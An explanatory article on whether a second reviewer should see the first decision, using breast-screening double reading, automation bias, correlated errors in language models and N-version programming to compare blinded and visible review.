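# Independent Blinded Verification Compared With Second Review of a Visible First Decision

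## What a second check is, and what the second person sees

A second check is a fresh judgment of a case that someone has already judged. Hospitals, crime laboratories, screening programmes and software teams rely on these checks, and either judge may be a person or a machine. Workplaces differ in whether the second judge knows the first answer, though they often don't mention this difference. In visible review, the second judge can see the first conclusion. Blinded verification withholds that conclusion, along with the first judge's notes and marks. In a third design, reveal after commitment, the second judge records an answer before seeing the first one and may then revise it.

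Breast screening illustrates the differences well, because the task hardly varies and programmes count their results. A woman without symptoms has her breasts X-rayed. A trained reader, usually a radiologist, examines the images (the mammogram) and decides whether they look normal or the woman should return for further tests (recall). In the United States, normally only one person reads the mammogram, but most European programmes have a second reader examine the same images. Suppose the first reader has overlooked a faint shadow and marked the mammogram normal.

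### One mammogram under three designs

In blinded verification, the second reader sees the images but not the first reader's verdict. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the English screening software shows only the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. The second reader knows that a colleague has read the case but not what the colleague thought. If she notices the shadow, she flags it, and the programme then has one "normal" and one "recall" on record for the case.

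Blinding can be incomplete. English second readers could still have looked through the paper notes, though Cooper and colleagues think few had the time. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) examines a Dutch programme in which the two radiologists could not see each other's opinions, but both could see whether the mammographer who took the images would have recalled the woman.

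Under visible review, the second reader opens the same images and sees that the first reader called them "normal". She may still find the shadow, but she may search less hard, and flagging it means contradicting a colleague. Visible review has an advantage if the first reader did flag the shadow, because the second reader then knows where to look.

Psychologists have long used reveal after commitment to study advice, and they call it the "judge-advisor system". *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on people who take advice from several AI systems, follows the usual steps. Participants make a prediction and rate their confidence, then see the AI's prediction with an explanation, then give a final answer and rate their confidence again. In the screening room, the second reader would enter "recall" or "normal" before seeing the first reader's opinion. She could then flag a shadow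 that only her colleague had noticed, or withdraw a correct flag of her own. Both of her answers stay on record, so others can see whether she changed her mind.

Some programmes combine the two designs. In Scottish breast screening, the second reader starts without the first reader's opinion but may choose to open it, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023). The researchers could not tell from the records which second readers had looked.

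### What happens when the readers disagree

The simplest rule is to recall a woman if either reader wants to, so the second reader can only add recalls. Coolen and colleagues studied a programme with this rule. The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers added 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer.

Most programmes prefer some form of arbitration, in which a third person or a panel settles the disagreement. Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read screening mammograms*, describe several versions. English centres send a split decision to a third reader or a group. In Norway each reader scores the mammogram from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more from either reader sends it to a consensus meeting. In Stockholm a consensus discussion is held even when both readers want to recall the woman, so she may still receive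 a normal result. The two original readers can also discuss the case themselves, an option that the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) list alongside a third reader. The arbiter need not be blind to the earlier assessments. In Scotland the arbiter sees both, so arbitration there is a review of two visible opinions.

Whether a second reader raises or lowers recall can depend on the rule for combining the two readers' decisions. Yee's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* reports a study in which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues examined the records of 805,206 women in England. The first readers alone would have recalled 4.76% of the women. If a flag from either reader had been enough for recall, the rate would have been 6.19%. With arbitration, it was 4.08%, lower than with one reader, even though the second readers found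 627 cancers that the first readers had missed.

Arbitration can also dismiss a correct flag. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, a Norwegian study, cites two earlier papers on women whose mammograms were flagged by a reader but dismissed at a consensus meeting. These women had more interval cancers (cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due) than women whom both readers had passed. We would expect some excess because a reader had seen something suspicious in the dismissed group, so the comparison does not show how many cancers a better panel would have caught.

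Visible review can also keep mistakes from reaching arbitration. Where only split decisions go to an arbiter, the arbiter never sees a mistaken recall that the second reader went along with.

### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Three measures recur in studies of second checks. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the check flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that are true cases. Coolen and colleagues' results for 99,013 screening examinations give all three measures, and the table cells they did not print can be calculated by subtraction.

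| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 704 | 2,858 | 3,562 |
| Not recalled | 162 | 95,289 | 95,451 |
| Total | 866 | 98,147 | 99,013 |

Sensitivity, from the first column, is 704 / 866, or 81%. Specificity, from the second, is 95,289 / 98,147, or 97%. The positive predictive value of recall, from the top row, is 704 / 3,562, or 20%. Four out of five recalled women were therefore healthy, even though the readers judged 97% of healthy women correctly. Healthy women outnumbered women with cancer by more than a hundred to one, so even a small error rate produced many false alarms. Some papers count biopsies instead of recalls, which gives a value of about 51% for the same programme. A positive predictive value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which was counted.

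The 162 cases in the lower left cell are interval cancers, and not all of them are mistakes. Some tumours were too small to see at the time of the screen or had not yet formed. According to the Norwegian study, when reviewers re-examine the earlier mammogram knowing that a cancer followed, they see the cancer in 20–25% of cases.

A second reader can improve one measure while worsening another. The European Commission pooled three studies and estimated that sensitivity was 75% for single reading and 83% for double reading with consensus or arbitration, while specificity was 95% for single reading and 96% for double. Double reading would therefore find roughly one more cancer and cause ten fewer false alarms per 1,000 women. But the Commission also estimated, from four studies, that double reading causes 443 more false alarms per 100,000 mammograms. The evidence on false alarms is weak, and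 the three pooled studies all date from the film era.

### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring occurs when an answer someone has already seen pulls their later judgment towards it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, showing that even an irrelevant number shifts people's estimates towards it. Radiologists call one form of it "alliterative error". Smith used the term in a monograph on errors in radiology for the tendency of a second radiologist to repeat the first one's mistake after reading the earlier report.

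When answers are numbers, researchers can measure the pull. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, explain the usual index, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60%, and settles on 50%. She has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points toward the AI's estimate, so her weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it. On average, people move about 0.3 of the way toward advice. In a study of general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI, the figure was about 0.54.

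Rosbach and colleagues point out that moving halfway towards advice is generally sensible when the advice is well meant and does not derive from one's own estimate, so a shift is not in itself an error. It does harm when the advice is wrong and the judge had better grounds for her own answer. Calculating the index also requires an initial answer, which is available with reveal after commitment but not with ordinary visible review. To study visible review, researchers must compare different groups or have the same people judge the cases twice.

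Rosbach and colleagues used the second approach. They had 28 pathology experts estimate tumour cell percentages unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates visible. Accuracy improved overall, but the experts also abandoned correct answers for wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%. Some of those reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since people seldom give the same estimate twice.

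Such reversals are examples of automation bias, in which people rely on a machine when their own check would have shown it was wrong. They may accept a false output, which is an error of commission, or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, which is an error of omission. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, found both. Correct software alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect software raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software.

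Anchoring and automation bias overlap, and some researchers treat anchoring on a machine's advice as part of automation bias. But a human colleague can also cause anchoring, whereas automation bias requires a machine and can occur even when the screen shows no answer to anchor on. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act describes automation bias as the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output.

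### What the check is for

Besides catching errors, a second check can measure how reliable the first judge is. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* describes an audit in which a screening unit collects the cancers that only one of two readers caught, works out each reader's hits and misses, and feeds the results back. A worrying pattern may lead to retraining.

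Agreement is a poor measure of readers' ability under visible review, because it partly reflects the second reader's deference to the first. Even under blinded verification, agreement is hard to interpret. De Vries and colleagues observe that low agreement raises doubts about the readers' ability, while high agreement suggests that the second reader adds little. Two excellent readers would nearly always agree, as would two readers who make the same mistakes, and the only way to distinguish these pairs is to check their decisions against the eventual diagnoses.

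Sometimes the main purpose of a second check is to share responsibility. Hospitals may require two nurses to sign for a medicine, and *Article 14* requires at least two people to confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them. A signature shows that a second person took part, but not what that person examined. On the children's wards in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, the two-signature rule had led to "primed" checks, in which the second nurse already has the first one's information. The researchers judged the process "performative at best". Staff may also disagree about what they are signing. At one English hospital trust in *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, the second signature was meant to cover the patient, the drug and the pump settings, but the nurses thought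 it covered only the contents of the bag or syringe.

### Two meanings of "independent"

Instructions for second checks often call for an "independent" judgment, but the word does not reliably indicate whether the second person can see the first decision. Coolen and colleagues use it for reading in which the second reader knows the first opinion. Cooper and colleagues write that two readers assessed the English mammograms independently, yet the software hid the first opinion for only 34.2% of the women. Gommers and colleagues apply the word to Sweden, Norway and England, although Norwegian readers could not see each other's assessments and most English second readers could. The European Commission distinguishes independence from blinding, referring to double reading that is "independent or dependent, blinded or not", but its recommendation does not specify which to use.

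Nursing guidance is stricter, but nurses often don't follow it. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, the second nurse should look at the first check only after completing her own. The review cites observations in which staff carried out over 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. Software engineers use "independent" differently. For NASA, independent verification means technical, managerial and financial independence from the project. A verifier with a separate budget and manager may still have read the developers' conclusions.

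A second judge can be independent in two separate ways: by not having seen the first answer, and by not sharing the first judge's weaknesses. Blinding ensures only the first. Dense breast tissue, for example, makes a mammogram harder for everyone to read, so two readers who have never communicated can both miss the same tumour. The number of these joint misses depends on the readers' error correlation, which is their tendency to be wrong on the same cases.

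The distinction is especially clear in AI systems. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all since superseded, 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. No model saw another's answers, yet their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. The figure probably overstates the models' shared weakness, because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, and a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

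*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by using multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%, though people would presumably also tend to choose the same tempting wrong answers. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. The marking model had answered every question separately, as in blinded verification, but it still scored weaker models too high because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

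## How many errors two checks catch when the second depends on the first

Two checks catch more errors than one, but how many more depends on whether the second judge tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose 1,000 cases each contain an error, and two judges working under blinded verification each miss one error in five. The first judge misses 200. If the second judge's misses are independent of the first's, she misses a fifth of those 200, so both judges miss 40. When misses are independent, the joint miss rate is the product of the two miss rates, here 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

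### When some errors are harder than others

This calculation assumes that all errors are equally easy to miss, but they seldom are. Pathologists, for instance, disagree far more about some skin biopsies than about others. Suppose that half of the 1,000 errors are easy to catch and each judge misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each judge misses 35%. Each judge still misses 20% overall. The first judge misses 25 easy errors and 175 hard ones. The second misses 5% of those 25 and 35% of those 175, so an average of 62.5 errors get past both judges. That is over 50% more than before, even though neither judge has seen the other's answer.

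The number rises because the errors that get past the first judge are not a fair sample. Seven in eight of them are hard, so the second judge misses 31% of them instead of her usual 20%. If *m* is the chance that a judge misses a particular error, the general formula is:

joint miss rate = average of *m*² = (average of *m*)² + variance of *m*

The variance measures how much difficulty varies between errors. Here every error's difficulty is 15 percentage points from the average, so the variance is 0.15² = 0.0225, and 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.0625. The simple product is correct only when all errors are equally hard, because the variance is then zero.

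Two judges may also find different things hard. If their miss rates on a given error are *a* and *b*, then:

joint miss rate = (average of *a*) × (average of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*

The covariance is positive when the two judges struggle with the same errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, explains that the covariance cannot be negative if both miss rates rise with the same underlying difficulty. If the second judge instead has the opposite weakness, and misses 35% of the errors the first judge finds easy and 5% of those the first finds hard, both judges miss the same error in 17.5 cases per 1,000, fewer than if their misses were independent. A second judge who missed half as many errors as the first, but struggled with the same ones, would leave 31 per 1,000. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*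 makes the corresponding point that programs developed by different methods are less likely to fail at the same time.

### When the second judge copies

Now return to the two similar judges, but under visible review, and suppose that half the time the second judge simply adopts the first answer. Of the 200 errors that the first judge missed, she copies his answer on 100, and all of those get through. She examines the other 100 properly and misses 31. The total is about 131 joint misses, more than three times the 40 that independence promised. If *c* is the share of answers she copies, then:

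joint miss rate = *c* × (average of *m*) + (1 − *c*) × (average of *m*²)

The problem does not show up in the second judge's own miss rate, which is still 20% because she copies the first judge's correct answers as well as the mistakes. The two judges also agree on 86% of the errors, up from 72.5% under blinded verification. A manager who looked only at accuracy and agreement might conclude that the check had improved.

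It also matters which answers she copies. People have more reason to defer when they are unsure, and they are more often unsure about hard cases. If she copied the answer in every hard case and in no easy one, she would still copy half of all answers, but joint misses would reach 176.

Nuclear safety engineers use a similar formula from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a method in a 1983 handbook that estimates how likely a person is to fail at a task after a failure at the previous one. At "high" dependence, one of the method's five levels, the chance of a second failure is (1 + *k*)/2, where *k* is the ordinary failure rate. When all cases are equally hard, this matches a second checker who copies the first half the time. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook's percentages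 had no documented technical basis, though engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park's estimates, from student operators on a reactor simulator, ran from 20% to 100% for different pairs of actions, but each rests on only one or two joint failures.

Yang and Park calculate dependence from how much the failure rate rises after an earlier failure:

dependence = (failure rate after an earlier failure − ordinary failure rate) / (1 − ordinary failure rate)

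For the two blinded judges, this formula gives (0.3125 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 14%. That is almost exactly the handbook's value for "moderate" dependence, although neither judge copied anything. When half the answers are copied, the formula gives 57%. If two judges have equal miss rates, the result is also the correlation between their errors. A high correlation under visible review therefore does not show how much the second judge deferred, because some of it would exist without deference. Researchers need a blinded comparison to measure that part separately.

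### Programs written separately

The difficulty model comes from software engineering, where it was applied to programs rather than judges. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, the computer runs all the versions, and the majority output is used. Engineers had borrowed the idea from hardware, where spare components wear out independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked whether programs would fail independently too. For each possible input, they considered the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on it. They proved that, even when failure rates are low, independently written versions fail independently, on average, only if this proportion is the same for practically every input.

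They illustrated the point with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 26% of trials, rather than the 25% expected if the coins were independent.

That gap is tiny, but it can be much larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, about 99% of inputs caused no failures in any version, and the average failure rate was 2 in 10,000. A majority vote among five versions cut the failure rate about a hundredfold. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have cut it more than a hundred-thousandfold. These figures are averages over many possible sets of programs, so a particular pair could still fail on entirely different inputs.

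Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how difficulty varied. Knight and Leveson supplied some in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Twenty-seven versions passed an acceptance test of 200 cases. The researchers then ran each version on a million more cases and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

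Of the 27 program versions, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. Shared teaching did not explain the pattern, because the common faults the researchers analysed involved programs from both universities.

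Four programmers made the subtle mistake of assuming that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. If so, the errors that reach a final check may be more correlated than the errors people initially make.

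The experiment used one small program, and Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to others. It also compared people who each solved a problem from scratch, not people who inspected someone else's solution. Some proponents of N-version programming criticized the work, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The main finding held when Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* reports 429 coincident failures among 48 AI-written versions, compared with 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Redundancy still helped, as majority votes among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests. But one very poor version accounted for more than half of the original average, so much of the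 gain came from outvoting it.

### The case for showing the first answer

So far, the second judge has copied the first answer blindly, so seeing it has only done harm. A better judge would treat the first answer as evidence, and there is a strong argument that such a judge should never be worse off for seeing it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a coherent decision-maker always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had anticipated the result decades earlier.

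The proof is that someone who decides without the evidence must choose one action for every situation, while someone who looks first can choose the best action for each thing she might learn. If the evidence never changes her mind, she can still take the action she would have chosen without it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz puts it mathematically: the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

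For example, a second judge examines 100 similar cases and correctly estimates a 30% chance of error in each. A missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, so she flags a case only if the chance of error exceeds 50%. Without the first judge's answers, she passes all 100 cases and is wrong about 30 of them.

Now she sees his answers. He has flagged 24 of the 30 errors (80%) and 7 of the 70 sound cases (10%). A case he flagged therefore has a 77% chance (24/31) of being an error, compared with 9% (6/69) for a case he passed. She flags the same 31 cases he did, and only 13 of her decisions are wrong (7 false alarms and 6 missed errors).

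She does not have to weigh his answer perfectly. He flags errors eight times as often as sound cases, so by Bayes' rule his flag should multiply the odds of an error by 8. If she gave it half that weight on a logarithmic scale, she would multiply the odds by only about 2.8, but she would still put the chance of an error at 55% and flag the case.

The second judge must not count the same evidence twice. Suppose the 100 cases all contain a misleading feature that has already made her suspicious, and that the same feature leads the first judge to flag 60% of the sound cases. He now flags 24 errors and 42 sound cases. A flag from him raises the chance of an error only from 30% to 36%, so she should still pass every case. If she instead relies on his usual false alarm rate of 10%, she will flag all 66 and make 48 wrong decisions, compared with the 30 she would have made without seeing his answers.

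Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI's predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. In the researchers' model, radiologists who only underweighted the AI would still do better with it than without it, but ignoring the overlap can make them do worse. The researchers measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five specialists because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

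The theorem supports using the first answer, but not necessarily showing it to the second judge before she decides. Under blinded verification, an arbiter can combine the two answers later. If the first answer is revealed after the second judge commits to her own, she can combine them herself. An arbiter who receives only a "yes" and a "no" lacks some information the second judge has, because she knows how sure she was. Asking both judges for a confidence rating would recover part of that information.

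### Why agreement means less when the second judge has seen the answer

Seeing the first answer makes a second judge's agreement less informative, even if she weighs that answer perfectly. In the first example above, the second judge followed the first in all 100 cases. Her decisions improved a great deal, but her agreement added no information beyond his answers.

Partial copying has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases contain an error, two judges each flag 80% of errors and 10% of sound cases, and the cases don't vary in difficulty. The first judge flags 80 errors and 90 sound cases, so a case he flags has a 47% chance of containing an error. Under blinded verification, the second judge also flags 64 of those errors and 9 of those sound cases, which raises the chance to 88% when both flag a case. If she instead copies his decision half the time, both flag 72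 errors and about 50 sound cases. The chance is then only 59%, and someone who treated the two flags as independent would wrongly put it at 88%.

The second judge's disagreement is just as informative when she can see the first decision. If she rejects a flag, the chance of an error is about 16% in either design, because in this simple model she can disagree only when she has not copied. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif et al., 2019) describes the extreme case of copying, in which several sources appear to agree but all rely on a single original source.

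The second judge may also misinterpret her own agreement with the first. Koehler and Beauregard (2006, *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*) asked Canadian students to guess the years of 100 historical events, such as the start of China's Ming dynasty and the completion of the Empire State Building.

One group guessed the year and then saw another student's guess, as in reveal after commitment. The other group saw another student's guess before making their own, as in visible review. Everyone then estimated the probability that the true year lay within a set interval around the other student's guess.

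By that point both groups had the same information, so a perfect Bayesian would have been equally confident in either order. But in all three experiments, the students who saw the guess first were more confident in it: 53.1% against 48.1%, 54.3% against 50.9%, and 54.4% against 48.8%. Both groups were far too confident. In the first experiment, the interval contained the true year only 18.5% of the time.

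The third experiment helps to explain why. Koehler and Beauregard told the students who had seen the guess to write down what they would have said without it. These answers were typically 22 years from the other student's guess, compared with 57 years for students who had answered before seeing it. The students had moved towards the guess without fully realising it, and then took the closeness of the two answers as a sign that the guess was right. Once the researchers accounted for that closeness, the difference in confidence disappeared.

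The effect on confidence was only three to six percentage points, and the participants were students guessing obscure dates, not experts examining evidence. The researchers also measured how close the answers were to the other student's guess, which does not show whether they became less accurate. They suggest that an unconscious pull towards someone else's opinion could partly correct for people's usual tendency to give their own too much weight.

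### False alarms depend on how disagreements end

In the copying model, blinding the second judge reduces joint misses but can raise or lower false alarms. Suppose each judge wrongly flags 10% of sound cases, again with constant difficulty. Among 1,000 sound cases, blinded judges both flag the same 10 and disagree about 180. If the second judge copies half the time, both flag the same 55 and they disagree about 90. The table combines these figures with the missed errors from the earlier example, in which half the errors were hard. The last row assumes an arbiter who settles 80% of disagreements correctly.

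| Rule for flagging a case | Missed per 1,000 errors: blinded | Missed per 1,000 errors: half copied | False alarms per 1,000 sound cases: blinded | False alarms per 1,000 sound cases: half copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either judge flags it | 63 | 131 | 190 | 145 |
| Both judges flag it | 338 | 269 | 10 | 55 |
| Arbiter settles disagreements | 118 | 159 | 46 | 73 |

If a flag from either judge is enough, blinding catches more errors but raises more false alarms. If both judges must flag a case, blinding catches fewer errors and raises fewer false alarms. If an arbiter settles disagreements and gets more than half of them right, blinding catches more errors and raises fewer false alarms, because more of the judges' mistakes show up as disagreements that the arbiter can correct. However, there are twice as many arbitrations to pay for.

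The recall rule also determines which kind of copying affects the outcome. Where either reader could recall a woman, as in the Dutch programme that Coolen and colleagues studied, a second reader who copied a recall made no difference, because the woman would be recalled anyway. A second reader who copied a "normal" could miss a cancer, but would also spare some healthy women a recall.

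## Breast screening: second readers who do and do not see the first decision

Smith introduced the term "alliterative error" in 1967 to describe repeated mistakes. As Cooper and colleagues summarise his argument, the first radiologist may have missed an abnormality or overstated the importance of a harmless finding. A radiologist who rereads an image can also repeat her own mistake.

Radiologists often list alliterative error among the causes of misdiagnosis, but few have measured it. In breast screening, one English and one Dutch study have compared blinded verification with visible review in working programmes. The Dutch programme recalled more women with blinding, while English centres recalled fewer. The rules for settling disagreements explain much of this difference.

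### The English comparison

Cooper and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded second reading using records for 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres. The records came from a trial, run between December 2012 and November 2014, that tested whether the order in which readers see mammograms affects their performance as they tire. The comparison was possible because the screening software also recorded whether the first opinion was hidden when the second reader saved her own.

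Fourteen centres blinded their second readers, 23 did not, and six did some of each. Blinding was not randomised. Every centre sent disagreements to arbitration.

| | Second reader blinded | First decision visible |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 382,490 | 736,701 |
| First reader's recall rate | 5.09% | 5.35% |
| Second reader's recall rate | 4.73% | 5.18% |
| Disagreement after a first-reader recall | 38.6% | 33.0% |
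| Final recall rate, after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Women with a cancer found at screening | 0.88% | 0.86% |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 22.1% | 20.6% |

Cooper and colleagues estimated how often second readers recalled women, using a statistical model that adjusted for the woman's age, the reader and the centre. For a first screen, if the first reader had recalled the woman, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time when the first decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. If the first reader had passed the woman, the second reader recalled her 2.32% of the time when that decision was visible and 2.33% when it was hidden. So English second readers seem to have been influenced by seeing a decision to recall but not by seeing a decision to pass, whereas Smith described both effects.

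Even a second reader who weighed the first opinion perfectly would react more to a recall than to a "normal". In the blinded group, about 1% of women had a cancer that was found at screening or in the next three years. The share was about 16% among women the first reader recalled and about 0.3% among those the first reader judged normal. A second reader therefore learns a lot from a recall and very little from a "normal", which she expects for almost every mammogram.

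Following the first reader's recall is thus not a mistake in itself. But if second readers had used the first reader's decisions well, visible review should have found more cancers or caused fewer false alarms, and there is no sign that it did either.

### How a copied recall bypasses the arbiter

Suppose the first reader wants to recall 1,000 women. A blinded second reader disagrees about 386 of them, and an arbiter looks at those cases again. A second reader who can see the recalls disagrees about only 330. The other 56 women normally go straight to further tests, because as far as the programme can tell, two readers have agreed. (Some English centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall, which would catch part of this group.)

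At the English rates, this adds up to about 2,200 women under visible review who would otherwise have gone to arbitration. If every woman whom both readers wanted to recall was recalled, arbiters in the blinded group upheld about 23% of disputed recalls. At that rate, they would have dismissed about 1,700 of the 2,200 recalls, or 2.3 per 1,000 women screened. The actual gap in final recall rates was 2.0 per 1,000. Copying could therefore account for the whole gap, though this does not prove that it does.

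### First readers differed too

The first readers' results are a reason for caution. First readers gave their opinions before the second readers did, so they could not have copied anyone, but they also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% compared with 5.35%). This difference is more than half the size of the difference between the blinded and unblinded second readers.

Cooper and colleagues offer several explanations. First readers may behave differently when they know that a colleague will see their decision, or readers may learn more from working without seeing each other's decisions. The centres that used blinding may also have had more experienced readers or served different women. Only the first two would be effects of blinding.

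The difference in positive predictive value looks especially doubtful, because the blinded group was already about as far ahead in relative terms before any second reader had looked at the images. Of the women recalled by the first readers, 15.8% had cancer when the second reader was blinded and 14.5% when the first decision was visible, a relative advantage of about 9%. The final figures were 22.1% and 20.6%, a relative advantage of about 8%.

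To deal with this problem, the researchers repeated the analysis in the six centres that used both designs. Among those 179,573 women, blinding was associated with 12% lower odds of recall, close to the 13% in the full data for women who had been screened before. This makes differences between centres a less likely explanation, but readers in the mixed centres still chose when to use blinding, and their choices may have differed.

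The evidence of copying is stronger. If readers at the visible-review centres had simply been more willing to recall women, their second readers should also have recalled more of those whom the first reader had passed, but they did not.

The study does not show that blinding increases cancer detection. The estimated odds of detection were 3% higher with blinding, but the plausible range ran from 3% lower to 9% higher. Once the researchers counted interval cancers over the following three years, sensitivity was 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without. Cooper and colleagues still recommend blinding for centres that arbitrate disagreements. Based on their figures, the likely benefit is a small reduction in false alarms.

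### Junior readers follow senior ones

In Scotland, second readers may open the first opinion, and its influence seems to depend on seniority. De Vries and colleagues studied 83,265 mammography examinations read by 11 people. Agreement between readers averaged 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when two readers always agree.

For four of the ten readers with enough data, agreement with the same partners differed significantly depending on whether they read first or second. Reading order should not affect agreement if neither reader sees the other's answer. Second readers also agreed more with first readers who had more years of experience than they had, and less with those who had fewer.

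De Vries and colleagues found no link between a pair's agreement and its recall or cancer detection rate. They suggest that newly qualified readers could start as second readers who see the first opinion, so they can learn from it. However, the researchers had no data on interval cancers, so they could not count the tumours that both readers missed. Some reader pairs had handled only a few hundred cases, too few for a reliable detection rate.

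### The Dutch comparison

The Dutch study has a better design for isolating the effect of blinding. Full blinding was impractical in the Netherlands before mammograms became digital. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a Dutch study from the film era, reports that second readers tried not to look at the first opinion, but they could still have seen it. Once mammograms were digital, programmes could easily hide the first opinion.

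In *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (2014), Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues took advantage of the change. From July 2009 to July 2011, a screening region in the south of the country switched between the two designs every month. Second readers examined 44,491 mammograms without knowing the first decision and 42,996 knowing it. Although the study was not randomised, it compared the two designs within one programme, so differences between centres cannot explain the result as they might in England.

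At the time, women were recalled if either reader flagged them, without arbitration. Under that rule, sensitivity was 83% with blinding and 76% with visible review. For every 1,000 women screened, blinding led to 4.4 more recalls, 0.9 more cancers found at screening and 0.6 fewer interval cancers. The increase in cancers found at screening could be due to chance, but the difference in sensitivity was statistically significant.

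About one in five of the extra recalls found a cancer, which is roughly the programme's normal yield. The positive predictive value of recall was 22% with blinding and 23% without. So second readers who could see a colleague's "normal" decision held back some suspicions that were as likely to be cancer as the average recall, as well as their weakest ones.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some low-grade tumours would never have harmed the woman and are treated needlessly. In the later Dutch data from Coolen and colleagues, 59% of the invasive cancers that only the second reader caught were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader caught. But the fall in interval cancers, which are found between screenings, suggests that blinding also helped readers find harmful tumours.

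The extra recalls also led to more needle biopsies in women who turned out not to have cancer. Cooper and colleagues cite a follow-up of the Dutch women in which ultrasound-guided biopsies in this group rose from 1.4 per 1,000 screens under visible review to 2.6 with blinding. Stereotactic biopsies, in which X-ray images guide the needle, rose from 4.7 to 5.9. The total increase was 2.4 benign biopsies per 1,000 screens, or between two and three for each additional cancer found at screening.

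### Why recalls rose in one country and fell in the other

In the Dutch results, the effect of blinding on recalls depends on the rule for disagreements. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2017), in *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus*, cite a further analysis by the Dutch team in which disagreements made up 57.2% of recalls with blinding and 29.1% with visible review. Combining those shares with the recall rates gives the first three rows of the table below. For the last row, a third radiologist later reviewed the disputed cases and decided which women he or she would have recalled. Cooper and colleagues report the resulting rates.

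| Per 1,000 Dutch women | Second reader blinded | First decision visible |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers wanted a recall | 14 | 20 |
| Only one reader wanted a recall | 19 | 8 |
| Recalled if either reader's flag is enough | 33 | 28 |
| Recalled if a third reader settles disagreements | 22 | 23 |

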